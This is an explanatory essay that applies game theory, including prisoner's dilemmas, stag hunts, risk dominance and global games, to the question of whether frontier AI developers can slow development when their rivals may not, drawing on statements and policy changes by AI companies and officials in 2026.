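# Risk dominance and the cost of being the lone AI developer to slow down

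## Why does a developer's choice to slow down depend on what its rivals do?

A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. During 2026, many leaders and employees of these frontier developers called for slower development, and many of them added that no company could slow down on its own. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to examine this second claim, which is about incentives. A developer that slows down while its rivals do the same roughly keeps its place in the market and gains time for safety work. If its rivals don't slow down, it may lose that place without much reducing the overall danger. Its decision therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and their decisions depend on what they expect it to do.

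### The calls to slow down in 2026

AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces the next AI systems, and most of the year's calls for restraint started from that fact. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,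 and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, though only about 10% of Anthropic's workforce and 3% of OpenAI's signed it, along with 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Anthropic had already acted on similar reasoning. In February Anthropic (2026) released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made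 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The chief executives joined in on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, but the other two need partners. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed the essay's direction within nine hours.

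David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, argued that the companies calling for restraint were themselves the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. In his view, they needed neither an antitrust exemption nor a government approval process to do so (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

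By the end of November the two sides had moved little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but wanted Congress to legislate a slower pace. Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large firms can afford and startups cannot. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observed that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay. By then, however, Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model by six weeks.

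Sacks's challenge has some force. If slowing down is good for the companies that want it, why do they need others to permit it or join them? The answer depends on what each developer stands to gain and lose, and a very simple model can show how.

### Slowing, racing and the acceleration level

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to slow or race. Slowing means accepting a smaller rise in capabilities than the developer could achieve, and using the time to make its systems safer. It can take several forms. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early argument for taking the idea seriously, Grace (2022) includes slower progress overall, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Amodei's "pacing" is milder, because model training continues but companies spend enough time aligning and safeguarding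 each model that outside evaluators can confirm they have done so.

Racing means improving capabilities as fast as money, talent and computing power allow, whether the developer wants to dominate the market or only fears that the other company will.

The acceleration level, θ (theta), represents the state of the world. It can be read as the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. At θ = 1 there is no speed-up, and at θ = 3 a research team does a year's work in four months. OpenAI used nearly the same terms when it endorsed the July statement, writing that at some point acceleration might be so high that the world would need to pace AI's advance. It gave no figure for that point.

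### The four payoffs

Two developers with two choices each can end up in four possible situations, and each developer assigns a payoff to every situation. The payoff is a single number for everything the developer cares about, which can include revenue, influence over how the technology develops, and its share of the harm if something goes badly wrong. The numbers below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to illustrate the case for racing.

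| This developer's payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | a = 3 | b = 0 |
| **It races** | c = 4 | d = 2 |

The rival faces the same table with the roles swapped. If both slow down, each gets 3. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the one that races gets 4.

The value of b can reflect safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Anthropic argued in February that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe by handing the lead to less careful companies. If that is right, even a developer that cares mainly about safety would put a low value on slowing alone.

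In such a table, a developer's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. A choice is dominant if it is the best reply to everything the rival might do, so the developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

### Three different games

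In the table, a developer whose rival slows gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. A developer whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore dominant, so both developers race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever the payoffs are in the order c > a > d > b.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help. A developer that was certain its rival would slow down would still race, because its payoff would be 4 instead of 3. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a law that penalizes racing, so the demand for a legal mandate makes the most sense in this situation.

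Now suppose that the payoff from racing against a slowing rival is only 2.5, perhaps because the danger of the developer's own systems outweighs the commercial gain, and that the payoff from racing against a racing rival is 0.5. If the rival slows, the best reply is to slow, since 3 is more than 2.5. If the rival races, the best reply is still to race, since 0.5 is more than 0. Each developer wants to match the other, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both race. This is called a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The order of the payoffs is now a > c > d > b. Reassurance matters a great deal in this game, because a developer confident that its rival will slow has no reason to race.

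If the danger is greater still, slowing may leave a developer better off than racing whatever the rival does. Slowing is then dominant, which requires a > c and b > d. Grace's example of this kind of coordination is that almost nobody in the world eats sand, even without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain by it. Her example of Victorian dress is closer to the stag hunt. People who find it more attractive than modern clothing still avoid wearing it in the street, largely because nobody else does.

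People usually described the developers' position in 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it a classic case, on the grounds that AI may be safer if everyone slows together but any developer that slows alone risks defeat. Those two claims amount to a > d and d > b, which also hold in a stag hunt. The game is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt only if c is larger than a, meaning that a developer would race even if it were sure that its rivals were slowing.

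There is little public evidence on that comparison. Kaplan's remark and the July signatories' complaint about competitive pressure both concern what to do when competitors are racing. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would buy time without costing developers their commercial advantage, which is a reason to think a is high but does not show that a exceeds c. The experts Nolan cited said the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that a slowdown was happening. That could mean that some of them expect rivals to cheat on an agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally mean that each would keep its word and cannot be sure the others would.

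Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe so much that it is in nobody's interest when cooperation is available. On their account, the game looks much more like a stag hunt.

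### How rising acceleration changes the game

The same two developers need not stay in one game. The signatories' worry was that faster automated research would outrun human understanding and control, and if so, racing grows more dangerous as θ rises. An illustrative calculation can put this into the table. Let both racing payoffs start at the values above when θ = 1, and let each fall by half a point for every further unit of θ:

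c = 4 − (θ − 1)/2 and d = 2 − (θ − 1)/2,

with a fixed at 3 and b at 0. The rate of decline is invented and estimates nothing. Racing against a slowing rival stops being worthwhile when c falls to 3, at θ = 3. Racing against a racing rival stops being worthwhile when d falls to 0, at θ = 5.

| θ | a | b | c | d | Best reply if the rival slows | Best reply if the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
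| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Slow | Race | Stag hunt |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Slow | Slow | Slowing is dominant |

A rival's racing also endangers a developer that has slowed, but the calculation leaves this out. If the rival's systems do the same harm whether or not the developer races too, that harm lowers b and d equally and doesn't change the developer's best reply. The danger that affects the choice is the one the developer's own racing adds.

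Two other assumptions matter more. One is that danger grows faster than the prize. Some advocates of racing draw the opposite lesson from acceleration. They argue that once AI can greatly speed up AI research, a decisive advantage over everyone else is close, so that is the worst time to fall behind. If rising θ adds more to the rewards of racing than to its risks, the developers may never leave the prisoner's dilemma.

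The other assumption is that c drops below a before d drops below b. This holds in the example because a developer loses more by slowing against a racer (d − b = 2 at the start) than it gains by racing against a slower rival (c − a = 1). If those sizes were reversed, the middle range would be a game of chicken, in which each developer wants to do the opposite of the other because one racer would be tolerable but two would be disastrous. The stag hunt better fits the competitive pressure that the signatories described, in which developers race because their rivals do.

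In the example, both developers race below θ = 3 and both slow above θ = 5. Acceleration levels between 3 and 5 form the coordination region, where both slowing and both racing are equilibria. At θ = 4, each developer would get 3 if both slowed and only 0.5 if both raced, so they agree that both slowing is better. But a developer that slows gets 0 if the other races. Whether it should take that risk depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow, and the other has to make the same guess about it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason of this kind for signing the July statement, saying the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

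Payoffs alone do not determine the outcome, because two pairs of developers with the same technology and the same fears could differ, one pair racing and the other slowing down, and both outcomes would be Nash equilibria. Economists have tried to predict which equilibrium players will reach, partly through risk dominance, a test of which choice is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do, and partly through global games, models in which each player sees the state of the world slightly differently. Nobody appears to have published an application of global games to AI developers, so any acceleration level at which a developer in these models switches from racing to slowing is, for now, an illustration and not a forecast.

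## When is slowing the risk-dominant choice?

At θ = 4 in the example above, both developers would rather slow together than race together, but each still has a reason to race. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named these two considerations payoff dominance and risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player prefers it to the other equilibria. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic equilibrium* that one equilibrium risk-dominates another if players who are unsure which of the two to play come to see the second as too risky.

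In a stag hunt, both developers slowing is always payoff-dominant, because a is larger than d. Whether it is also risk-dominant depends on all four payoffs. "Risk" here means the risk of misjudging the rival. The payoffs already include any danger from AI itself, so racing can be risk-dominant even when both developers agree that it is more dangerous.

### The test at even odds

When the two developers face the same payoffs, the test is short. Suppose a developer has no idea what its rival will do and gives each choice a probability of one half. Slowing then brings it (a + b)/2 on average, and racing brings it (c + d)/2. Slowing is risk-dominant when the first average is higher:

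a + b > c + d.

In the MIT lecture slides *Global Games*, Yildiz likewise equates risk dominance in symmetric games of this size with being the best response to a uniform belief.

Moving the terms around gives two ways to read the condition. The first is

a − d > c − b.

The left side is the gain from joint slowing over joint racing, a − d. The right side is the lone-slowing gap, which is the payoff from racing alone (racing while the rival slows) minus the payoff from slowing alone. Showing that a joint slowdown would leave every company better off establishes that a − d is positive, but slowing is risk-dominant only if a − d is also larger than the lone-slowing gap.

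The second reading is

a − c > d − b.

The left side is what a developer loses by breaking a joint slowdown, and the right side is the lone loss, what it gives up by slowing while its rival races. A developer that races because it wrongly expects its rival to race loses a − c, and one that slows because it wrongly expects its rival to slow loses d − b. Slowing is risk-dominant when a − c is larger than d − b.

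In an invented example with a = 10, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 6, both developers prefer slowing together, which gives each of them 10, to racing together, which gives each of them 6. Racing is still risk-dominant, because at even odds it is worth 7 on average and slowing is worth 6. The gain from joint slowing is 4, which is less than the lone-slowing gap of 6. In the second reading, a developer loses 2 by breaking a joint slowdown and 4 by slowing alone.

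This is the same game as the stag hunt van Damme uses to introduce the subject, which has payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2. Subtracting 2 from each payoff in the example and halving the result gives his numbers. Neither step changes the test's result, because the test depends only on the relative sizes of the differences between payoffs.

### How sure of its rival must a developer be?

Few developers are completely ignorant about their competitors. Let p be the probability that a developer gives to its rival slowing. Slowing is at least as good as racing when

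pa + (1 − p)b ≥ pc + (1 − p)d.

Collecting the terms in p and 1 − p turns this into p(a − c) ≥ (1 − p)(d − b), and solving for p gives the lowest probability that justifies slowing:

p = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

In the example this required probability is 4/(2 + 4), or 2/3, so a developer that is less than two-thirds sure its rival will slow should race. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), a laboratory study, uses the complement of this probability. It defines the basin of attraction of the cooperative choice as the highest probability of the rival *not* cooperating at which cooperation is still worthwhile, which is 1/3 here. In a symmetric game, slowing is risk-dominant exactly when the required probability is below one half.

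If b rises from 2 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the lone loss falls from 4 to 1. The required probability falls to 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3, so slowing becomes risk-dominant. Neither developer receives b in either equilibrium, since each still gets 10 if both slow and 6 if both race. But b matters because a developer deciding whether to slow has to consider the possibility that the other will race.

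The payoff for cooperating alone can greatly change how sure a player must be that the other will cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues give two small games that differ only in this payoff, which is −1 in the first and −100 in the second. Under the formula, the probability that the other player cooperates must be at least 1/3 in the first game and about 98% in the second. They remark that cooperation is an intuitive prediction in the first game but a less obvious one in the second, where even a small doubt about the other player is enough to rule it out.

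Raising the payoff from joint slowing also helps. Adding the same three points to a instead of b lowers the required probability to 4/9, which makes slowing risk-dominant. But increasing a can never bring the required probability to zero, because the developer would still lose something if it slowed while its rival raced. Removing that loss does bring it to zero. A government could reward companies that join a verified slowdown or protect a company that slows when others don't.

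The same formula applies to the earlier illustration, where both racing payoffs fell by half a point for each unit of acceleration, θ. The loss from breaking joint slowing is (θ − 3)/2 and the loss from slowing alone is (5 − θ)/2. These add up to 1, so the required probability is (5 − θ)/2, which falls as acceleration rises.

| Acceleration level θ | Loss from breaking joint slowing | Lone loss | Required probability | Risk-dominant choice |
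|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | Race |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Neither |
| 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | Slow |

All three levels lie in the coordination region, but the confidence that slowing calls for drops quickly across it.

A cautious developer may need more confidence than the formula implies. In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) call one action safer than another if greater risk aversion always widens the range of beliefs at which a person prefers it. They prove that, with two possible states of the world, an action is safer exactly when its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. Racing is therefore safer here, since it pays 8 or 6 while slowing pays 10 or 2. If the payoffs are sums of money and the developer values them by their square roots, a common way to represent caution, the required probability rises from 67% to about 76%.

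That calculation treats the 8 and the 6 as certain. If each is an average over a large profit and a small chance of disaster, caution also makes racing less attractive, and the required probability could rise or fall.

### Should the better outcome win anyway?

Both developers slowing down becomes an equilibrium at θ = 3, and payoff dominance selects it from that point on, but risk dominance selects racing until θ reaches 4.

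Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. They assumed that rational players can count on one another to act on a shared interest. A related argument goes back to Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining. If players know they would agree on the better outcome if they talked, they can choose it without talking.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that such arguments come close to assuming the collective rationality they are supposed to establish. To test intuition, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both people do best if both accept. By the formula above, though, you should accept only if you are at least 90% sure the other person will, and van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk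 beforehand.

Talking may not help much, for a reason Robert Aumann gave in 1990. In the game with payoffs 10, 2, 8 and 6, a developer that intends to race gets 8 if its rival slows and only 6 if its rival races. Even a developer that intends to race would therefore urge its rival to slow, and the rival knows this. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten conceded the point in the postscript to their book. They wrote that free communication might not be enough to produce the payoff-dominant outcome, and that players would need payoff dominance built into their idea of rationality from the beginning.

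If Aumann is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the July statement are weak evidence of whether either company would slow down, because a company planning to race would also benefit from a rival's restraint. But his argument covers talk that requires no sacrifice, and Anthropic gave something up by delaying for six weeks. Van Damme mentions a result by Sjaak Hurkens about players who can publicly give up some of their own payoff before the game starts. When those players have common interests, only the outcome they like best passes one strict test of equilibrium. This is a reason to take a delay like Anthropic's more seriously than a signature, though Hurkens's players are far more sophisticated reasoners than any company is likely to be.

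Another weakness of payoff dominance is that it can depend on things a developer's own choice doesn't affect. Suppose a rival's racing brings a developer an extra 5 points whether or not the developer races too, perhaps through medical advances that everybody shares. Then b rises to 7 and d to 11. The required probability is still 2/3 and the best replies don't change, but both racing is now the payoff-dominant outcome. Harsanyi and Selten ruled out this kind of dependence when they derived risk dominance, by including an axiom that two games with the same best replies must have the same risk-dominant equilibrium.

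Harsanyi later changed his mind. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and used those measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. The most likely equilibrium is the solution. According to van Damme, Harsanyi also proposed to stop comparing the equilibria's payoffs, which removed payoff dominance from the theory.

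Harsanyi's later position seems the better starting point for competing AI companies. They have strong reasons to doubt one another, and assuming they will act on their common interest ignores most of the problem. But risk dominance has a weakness too, because it assumes even odds. Van Damme and Carlsson call the uniform beliefs in Harsanyi and Selten's approach somewhat ad hoc, and derive their own selection rule from small errors in what each player observes. A developer with good evidence about its rival should compare that evidence with the required probability instead of assuming even odds.

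### Developers with different stakes

Real developers differ in size, funding and how much they worry about catastrophe, so each needs its own four payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten's rule for this case multiplies the two developers' losses. With subscripts for developers 1 and 2, slowing is risk-dominant when

(a₁ − c₁)(a₂ − c₂) > (d₁ − b₁)(d₂ − b₂).

In words, the product of the losses from breaking joint slowing must exceed the product of the lone losses. Here is an illustrative pair:

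| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from breaking joint slowing | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Lone loss | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Racing is risk-dominant because the developers' losses from slowing alone multiply to 10, compared with a product of 8 for slowing. If the second developer's loss from slowing alone fell from 5 to 3, the first product would fall to 6 and slowing would be risk-dominant.

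Comparing products rather than sums avoids the need for a common unit, which may not exist for one company's market share and another's sense of responsibility. If developer 1's payoffs were on a scale ten times as large, both products would grow tenfold and the answer would stay the same, but comparing sums could give a different answer.

Equivalently, slowing is risk-dominant when the probabilities that each developer needs to assign to the other slowing add up to less than 100%. In the table, developer 1 needs a probability of 2/(4 + 2), or 33%, and developer 2 needs 5/(2 + 5), or 71%. The sum is just over 100%, so racing is risk-dominant. After the cut, developer 2 needs 60%, which lowers the sum to 93% and makes slowing risk-dominant.

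Harsanyi and Selten's account of how players form expectations explains why the sum matters. Each developer estimates how likely its rival is to slow. The rival doesn't know that estimate and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Developer 1 slows whenever its estimate is above 33%, so developer 2 gives it a 67% chance of slowing. That is just short of the 71% developer 2 needs, so it races. Developer 1 reasons the same way, gives developer 2 only a 29% chance of slowing, and races too. After the cut, developer 2 needs 60% and still expects 67%, while developer 1 still needs 33% and now expects 40%, so both slow.

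Developer 2 would still race at even odds, since it needs at least a 60% chance that developer 1 will slow. It slows because it has grounds to think the chance is higher than that. For unequal developers, then, the risk-dominant choice need not be each one's best choice at even odds.

Helping the more willing developer can also persuade the reluctant one. Suppose developer 2's lone loss stays at 5 and developer 1's falls from 2 to 1. The products are then 8 and 5, so slowing is risk-dominant. Developer 1 now needs only 20% confidence that developer 2 will slow. Developer 2 therefore expects developer 1 to slow with 80% probability, above the 71% that developer 2 needs.

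These rules are for two developers, and theorists agree less about larger groups. Suppose a slowdown works only if everybody joins. Each developer gets 1 if all of them slow, 0 if it slows while anyone else races, and x if it races, whatever the others do. With two developers, slowing is risk-dominant whenever x is below 0.5. With three, a rule by Werner Güth that uses the same products keeps the limit at 0.5, but Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure lowers it to about 0.38. In Van Damme and Carlsson's model, each player sees a slightly noisy private signal of x, and the limit is one third.

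## Why do small private doubts leave a single threshold?

Risk dominance assumes even odds. Global games, in which players receive slightly noisy private signals, offer a way to derive them. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in such games with two players and two choices, careful reasoning forces both players to make the risk-dominant choice as the noise shrinks towards zero. Two AI developers that were each slightly unsure of the acceleration level would then share a single threshold, racing below it and slowing above it, even where racing together and slowing together are both Nash equilibria.

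### An example without noise

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, explain the argument with an example from van Damme and Carlsson in which two players decide whether to invest. Investing is risky because it pays more if the other player also invests. Slowing down is likewise more beneficial if the other developer does it too, so it can replace investing in the example.

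| This developer's payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **It races** | 0 | 0 |

Slowing becomes more attractive as θ rises, and a developer that slows alone pays a penalty of 1. Racing always pays 0.

Suppose that θ is common knowledge, which means that both developers know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. There are then three ranges:

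- If θ is above 1, slowing pays more than 0 even for a developer that slows alone, so slowing is dominant.
- If θ is below 0, slowing pays less than 0 even in company, so racing is dominant.
- If θ is between 0 and 1, the best reply is to do whatever the rival does. This is the coordination region.

In this example θ is measured in units of payoff, whereas in the earlier illustration it was the research speed-up. In that illustration, a developer gained (θ − 3)/2 by slowing if its rival slowed, and 1 less than that if its rival raced. A speed-up of 3 corresponds to θ = 0 in the new table, and a speed-up of 5 corresponds to θ = 1. The racing payoffs differ between the two examples, but a developer's best reply depends only on what it gains by slowing instead of racing, which is the same in both.

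### A private signal for each developer

Suppose that neither developer knows θ exactly. One might judge acceleration from how fast its engineers finish projects, and the other from the results of its training experiments. Each gets a signal equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before they see their signals, the developers consider every value of θ equally likely. This is unrealistic, but it matters little when σ is small, because almost any smooth prior belief is nearly flat over the narrow range of values that are plausible after a precise signal.

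A developer that receives the signal x expects θ to be x, with a standard deviation of σ. Its best guess of the rival's signal is also x, but with a standard deviation of √2σ, because the two signals have independent errors. From the developer's viewpoint, the rival's signal is therefore equally likely to be above or below x, no matter how small σ is or whether x is 0.2 or 0.9.

The simplest strategy is to slow if the signal is above some cutoff k and to race otherwise. If both developers use the same cutoff, one whose signal is exactly k believes that there is a probability of one half that its rival's signal is lower, in which case the rival races. Slowing is then worth

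½ × k + ½ × (k − 1) = k − ½

on average, and racing is worth 0. The developer has to be indifferent at its cutoff, because if it preferred slowing there, it would also want to slow at slightly lower signals. The cutoff must therefore be ½.

A value of ½ corresponds to a speed-up of 4 in the earlier illustration, the point where slowing became risk-dominant. The even odds now follow from what each developer can infer about its rival's signal.

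### Ruling out choices from both ends

This calculation leaves open whether the developers might use another kind of strategy, such as slowing at a scattered set of signals. Van Damme and Carlsson exclude that possibility by eliminating, round by round, every choice a sensible developer would not make.

In the first round, whatever its rival does, a developer slows if its signal is above 1 and races if its signal is below 0.

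In the second round, each developer takes into account that the other has got this far. Suppose that σ is 0.2, an illustrative figure, and that a developer's signal is 0.95. The worst case for slowing is that the rival races at every signal below 1. But the rival's signal has only a 57% chance of being below 1, so slowing is worth at least 0.95 − 0.57 = 0.38, and the developer should slow. The same reasoning covers all signals down to the one that equals the rival's chance of being below 1, which is the solution of

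x = Φ((1 − x)/(√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ at 0.2, the solution is 0.78.

The same reasoning applies at the lower end. Even if its rival slows at every signal above 0, a developer whose signal is 0.05 faces a 43% chance that the rival's signal is below 0. Slowing is therefore worth at most 0.05 − 0.43 = −0.38, so the developer should race.

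Each round then uses the bounds from the round before:

| Round | A developer races if its signal is below | A developer slows if its signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The two bounds converge to ½, because a bound stops moving only at a signal equal to the probability that the rival's signal is lower, and that probability is always one half. Less noise slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit. If σ is 0.02, for instance, the second round lowers the upper bound only to 0.95.

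A developer with a signal of 0.6 therefore slows because of what it and its rival would do at acceleration levels above 1, even if both are practically certain that θ is far from 1. Van Damme and Carlsson describe this in their paper on stag hunts as a "remote influence" of the dominance regions on everything between them.

A company's board seems very unlikely to work through these rounds. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that they assume much more rationality in their players than Rousseau did in his hunters, who did not even think about the next day. But Morris and Shin point out that a developer can reach the same decision much more simply. It estimates θ from its signal, treats its rival as equally likely to slow or race, and picks the better choice. The belief in even odds is wrong away from the threshold, since a developer with a precise signal of 0.9 can be almost sure that its rival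 will slow. The choice is still right, because a developer that would slow at even odds has even more reason to slow if its rival probably will too.

### Half of the lone penalty

The penalty of 1 for slowing alone was arbitrary. Let the lone penalty be any positive number L, so that a developer gets θ if both slow and θ − L if it slows alone. The coordination region then runs from 0 to L. A developer at the cutoff k still has a one-half chance of slowing alone, so it expects k − L/2 from slowing, and the switching threshold is

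θ* = L/2.

Each extra unit of the lone penalty, L, raises the threshold by half a unit. Developers switch to slowing down at 0.3 if L is 0.6 and at 0.8 if L is 1.6, although in both cases they would gain by slowing together at any level above 0.

The lone penalty is a − b, the payoff from slowing together minus the payoff from slowing alone. The lone loss, d − b, equals L − θ, so it shrinks as acceleration rises while L stays fixed.

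### How can tiny errors matter so much?

Even an error of a thousandth of a unit removes one of two equilibria, because it leaves developers uncertain about each other. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty about the state from uncertainty about what others will do. As the errors shrink, each developer becomes almost certain of the state, θ, but a developer at the cutoff remains just as unsure whether its rival's signal is above or below its own. Halving every error halves the typical distance between the two signals without changing the chance that the rival's is higher. Morris and Shin borrow Douglas Hofstadter's phrase "reverberant doubt" for the way a small doubt about whether others will cooperate can grow as people think about one another's thinking.

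The developers lack common knowledge. Suppose that σ is 0.006 and both signals are 0.4. By Morris and Shin's formula, each developer is then at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2. Each is also at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this, and the chain continues for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, slowing together would be an equilibrium. Instead, both race because their signals are below the threshold of ½.

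A developer can be 99% sure that its rival's signal is above some value only if its own signal is higher than that value by a few times σ. Each further level of "sure that the other is sure" requires a signal higher by another such margin, so no signal is high enough for every level. Smaller errors reduce the margin but never eliminate it.

### The general rule and its assumptions

Morris and Shin (2000) extend the result to a very large group of identical players and to payoffs that need not follow straight lines. Let π(l, θ) be what a developer gains by slowing instead of racing when a share l of the other developers slow. The switching threshold is the value θ* at which

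∫₀¹ π(l, θ*) dl = 0.

The developer averages its gain from slowing over every possible share of others slowing, from none to all, giving each share equal weight. The threshold is where this average is zero. Morris and Shin call the equal weighting Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. It is the same uniform belief as before, but about many rivals instead of one. A developer at the threshold has no idea how its signal ranks, so the share of others who have higher signals, and will therefore slow, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the payoff from slowing is θ − 1 + l and the payoff from racing is 0, the average gain is θ − ½, so the threshold is again ½.

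The rule depends on five assumptions about payoffs, some of them easier to accept for AI developers than others.

The argument depends on slowing never becoming less worthwhile as more developers slow. This fits a company that fears being left behind, but may not fit one that would be tempted to race because everyone else had stopped and left the market open. Morris and Shin show that a weaker condition can be enough if the noise is well behaved. The gain from slowing may then fall over some range as the share of others slowing grows, as long as it changes sign only once, from negative to positive. Under this condition, there is only one equilibrium in which all developers use the same cutoff, and the averaging rule still gives that cutoff. Morris and Shin do not rule out other kinds of equilibria in general, but Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner do so for a model of bank runs with uniformly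 distributed errors.

The model also assumes that slowing does not become less worthwhile as acceleration rises. Advocates of racing who expect the prize to grow faster than the danger reject this assumption. If they are right, the model does not support a threshold above which developers slow.

A more technical requirement is that the average gain be zero at only one value of θ. Otherwise the rule would give several candidate thresholds.

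Limit dominance, the assumption that starts the elimination, requires one acceleration level so high that a developer would slow even if every rival raced, and another so low that it would race even if every rival slowed. Both levels must be possible, but neither has to be likely. The low level is easy to believe in, because a company has little reason to hold back when AI barely speeds up research. The high level is more doubtful. Without such a level, nothing would rule out racing even when acceleration is at its highest, so everyone racing would remain an equilibrium at every acceleration level.

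Finally, the average gain must change smoothly with the signal, though the gain itself may jump. In an example from Oyama's lecture *Global Games I* (2023), a joint effort succeeds once the share taking part exceeds 1 − θ. Taking part reduces a participant's payoff by c whether or not the effort succeeds, and success adds 1. If the effort is a slowdown and θ is acceleration, fewer developers have to join as acceleration rises. At a given θ, one more participant can turn failure into success, but the average gain is θ − c, so the threshold is c.

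If some acceleration levels are more likely than others to begin with, Morris and Shin need slightly stronger versions of these conditions, and the rule holds only approximately. The approximation can be made as close as one likes by making the noise small enough.

### When doubts fail to settle the outcome

Shared information can restore several equilibria. Suppose that, besides its private signal, each developer sees the same public estimate of θ, perhaps from an evaluator they both trust. A developer whose signal is below that estimate expects its rival's signal to be higher than its own, so it no longer thinks higher and lower are equally likely. If the public estimate is precise enough, the developers can coordinate around it, and both slowing and both racing may again be equilibria. For the linear example with normal errors, Morris and Shin calculate how precise the private signals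 must be to guarantee a single equilibrium whatever the public estimate is. If the public estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the private signals can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.034. Yildiz adds that if both kinds of error shrink together in a certain proportion, there is a single threshold, but it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the public estimate. An official measure of acceleration could therefore make the developers' behaviour harder to predict, although a high reading would also make it easier for them to slow together.

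The developers might try to create shared information by telling each other their signals. Morris and Shin discuss this possibility for two players, drawing on work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris. If a player benefits from the other's investing only if it invests too, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and reach the best joint outcome. If a player benefits from the other's investing whether or not it invests, as AI developers probably do, Aumann's objection to such talk applies and fully honest reports can't produce that outcome, though partly informative talk may still help.

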